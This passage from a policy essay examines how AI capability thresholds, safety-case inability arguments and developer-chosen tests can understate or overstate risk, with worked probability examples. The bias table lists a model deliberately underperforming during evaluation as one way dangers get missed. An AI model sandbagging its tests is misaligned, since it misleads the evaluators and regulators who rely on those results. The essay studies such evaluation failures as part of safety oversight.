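Errors of this size are plausible. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Regulators in other industries don't agree on an acceptable risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the maximum yearly probability they allow ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

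Companies can also exploit the uncertainty. If a low risk estimate lets a company release its model, the company has a reason to produce one, and outsiders will find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody estimates the total. This helps only if the assessors don't all err in the same direction. If five assessors each set their probability a fifth too low, multiplying the five gives about a third of the true risk. Estimates of chemical risks had the opposite problem, because cautious assumptions compounded and made them too high.

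Capability thresholds suffer less from these problems because evaluators can test a model more reliably than they can forecast an attack. But a capability threshold set without a risk estimate may restrict a harmless ability, or allow far more risk in biology than in hacking. Risk estimates can reveal such mistakes even when they are too rough to set an exact threshold.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

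Engineers in some industries have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

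Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute now called AISI set out such an argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). Their template starts with the easiest way to cause unacceptable harm, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with that probably can't help with anything harder. In their example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.

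Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer. They set the cutoff at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model can't raise a non-expert to that level, even with good elicitation, the developer concludes that it doesn't pose this risk. Bias can enter at each step:

| Step | Example of a fault | Error it encourages |
|---|---|---|
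| Choosing the threat | Evaluators don't know about a secret method of attack | Missed danger |
| Choosing the tasks | The tasks are tidier than a real attack | False alarm |
| Choosing the tasks | The developer picks tasks that its model does badly | Missed danger |
| Setting the cutoff | The apprentices in the comparison group don't try hard, so the cutoff is too low | False alarm |
| Running the tests | Elicitation is weak, or the model underperforms on purpose | Missed danger |

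Goemans and colleagues pay most attention to understatement, which makes sense when a developer argues that a model is safe because it scores below a cutoff. If tidy tasks overstate a model's ability and it still scores below the cutoff, its real-world ability is even lower, so the argument holds. Overstatement can only stop a developer from making this argument for a safe model. To guard against hidden ability, the template recommends "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", meaning thresholds with a safety margin.

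The template treats each claim as simply true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If an argument needs five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety has a flaw, so the probability of danger can be lower than the remaining 23%. But to keep it below the running example's 10%, the developer would have to show that the model is dangerous in less than 44% of the cases where the argument is flawed.

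Inability arguments also stop working when a model becomes capable enough. OpenAI could not make one for hacking once it believed that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. The case for safety then has to rest on safeguards, which need their own tests.

### Harm to outsiders, lost benefits and lost trust

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds, and better incentives, because most of the harm falls on people outside the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more bluntly that technology companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and should not write their own safety rules.

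This is a strong argument for counting everyone's losses, but it doesn't justify unlimited caution. In the running example, the best cutoff for a developer that bears only a ninth of the harm is 50. Counting outsiders' losses lowers it to 40.4. The argument gives no reason to go lower, because the 9 to 1 ratio already includes those losses.

People who would have benefited from a model often have no say in the decision to withhold it. A patient who might have had a new drug sooner is in the same position as the victim of an attack, who had no say in the decision to release a model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes government action that, justified or not, made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A regulator that can only do nothing or shut a model down will make more harmful mistakes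 than one that can also restrict it.

The way governments regulate can add costs even if the cutoff is right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is expensive, confusing and self-defeating. This argument addresses who should set the cutoff, not how strict it should be, and a single law with a badly placed cutoff would apply the same mistake nationwide.

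False alarms may also weaken later warnings, as Gekker and colleagues argue. To see how much this could matter, suppose a regulator tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and chooses between two cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Cost if developers heed every warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Lenient | 7 | 8 | 35 |

The strict cutoff is better if developers always comply, but three quarters of its warnings are false. If developers come to ignore a fifth of its warnings, two dangerous models get through and the loss rises to 42, more than with the lenient cutoff. The strict cutoff loses its advantage once developers ignore about one warning in twelve, assuming they would still heed every warning from the lenient cutoff.

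Gekker and colleagues present the loss of trust as a possibility and have not measured it. It may also depend on the content of the warning. A developer that announces "this model is dangerous" and turns out to be wrong loses more credibility than one that announces "we can't rule out danger". Missed dangers also damage trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the AI incidents of summer 2026 as a reason for stricter rules. A regulator with legal powers depends less on trust, since it can enforce a warning a developer would prefer to ignore.

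### When the tested company chooses the test

So far, the running example has assumed that the test is equally likely to overstate or understate what the model can do. That assumption is hard to defend if the company whose model is being tested also chose the test. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which a model does badly.

Suppose there are several respectable tests of the same ability. Each has a bias somewhere between −12 and +12, independent of the others, and the noise has been averaged away. The company runs them all and reports only the lowest score. If it runs *k* tests and reports a score between 38 and 62, the probability of danger is:

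*p* = 1 − ((62 − score) / 24)*ᵏ*

| Tests the company ran | Probability of danger if it reports 45 | Expected-cost cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 40.4 |
| 3 | 64% | 38.8 |
| 5 | 82% | 38.5 |

Each test is as likely to overstate as to understate capability, but the reported score usually understates it. With three tests, a model that looked probably safe is now probably dangerous. The cutoff changes much less than the probability of danger, because missing a danger would do so much harm that the cutoff was already close to 38, its lowest possible value. A regulator that requires safeguards unless the evidence rules out danger would already use 38, so selecting which score to report would not affect its decisions.

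Publishing every result removes much of the problem. If the three scores were 45, 52 and 57, only an ability between 45 and 57 is consistent with all of them, and the probability of danger is 58%. If the scores were 45, 46 and 48, the range is 36 to 57 and the probability is 33%. A company with consistent results therefore has a reason to publish them all, because a regulator that sees only the lowest score should assume a higher probability of danger.

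To address this incentive, the EU code requires developers to report all the test results relevant to understanding a risk, along with random samples of the model's answers. They must normally also bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. A developer that searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. In the running example, that would mean a wider bias interval and a lower cutoff, which gives the developer a reason to search hard.

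Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers, and a verifier known for strictness might lose clients. Government licensing would counter this only if the government checked the verifiers' work and withdrew licences from lenient ones. Federal examiners wouldn't depend on a company's fees, but they could be too strict. The public is likely to blame an examiner who approves a model that later causes a disaster, whereas few people will notice the benefits lost when an examiner holds back a safe one.

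Companies also have an incentive to inflate scores, because they advertise their models' skill at programming and research. If a company gives its model a large computing budget and the best tools for an advertised programming benchmark, a regulator can require the same budget and tools in the hacking test.
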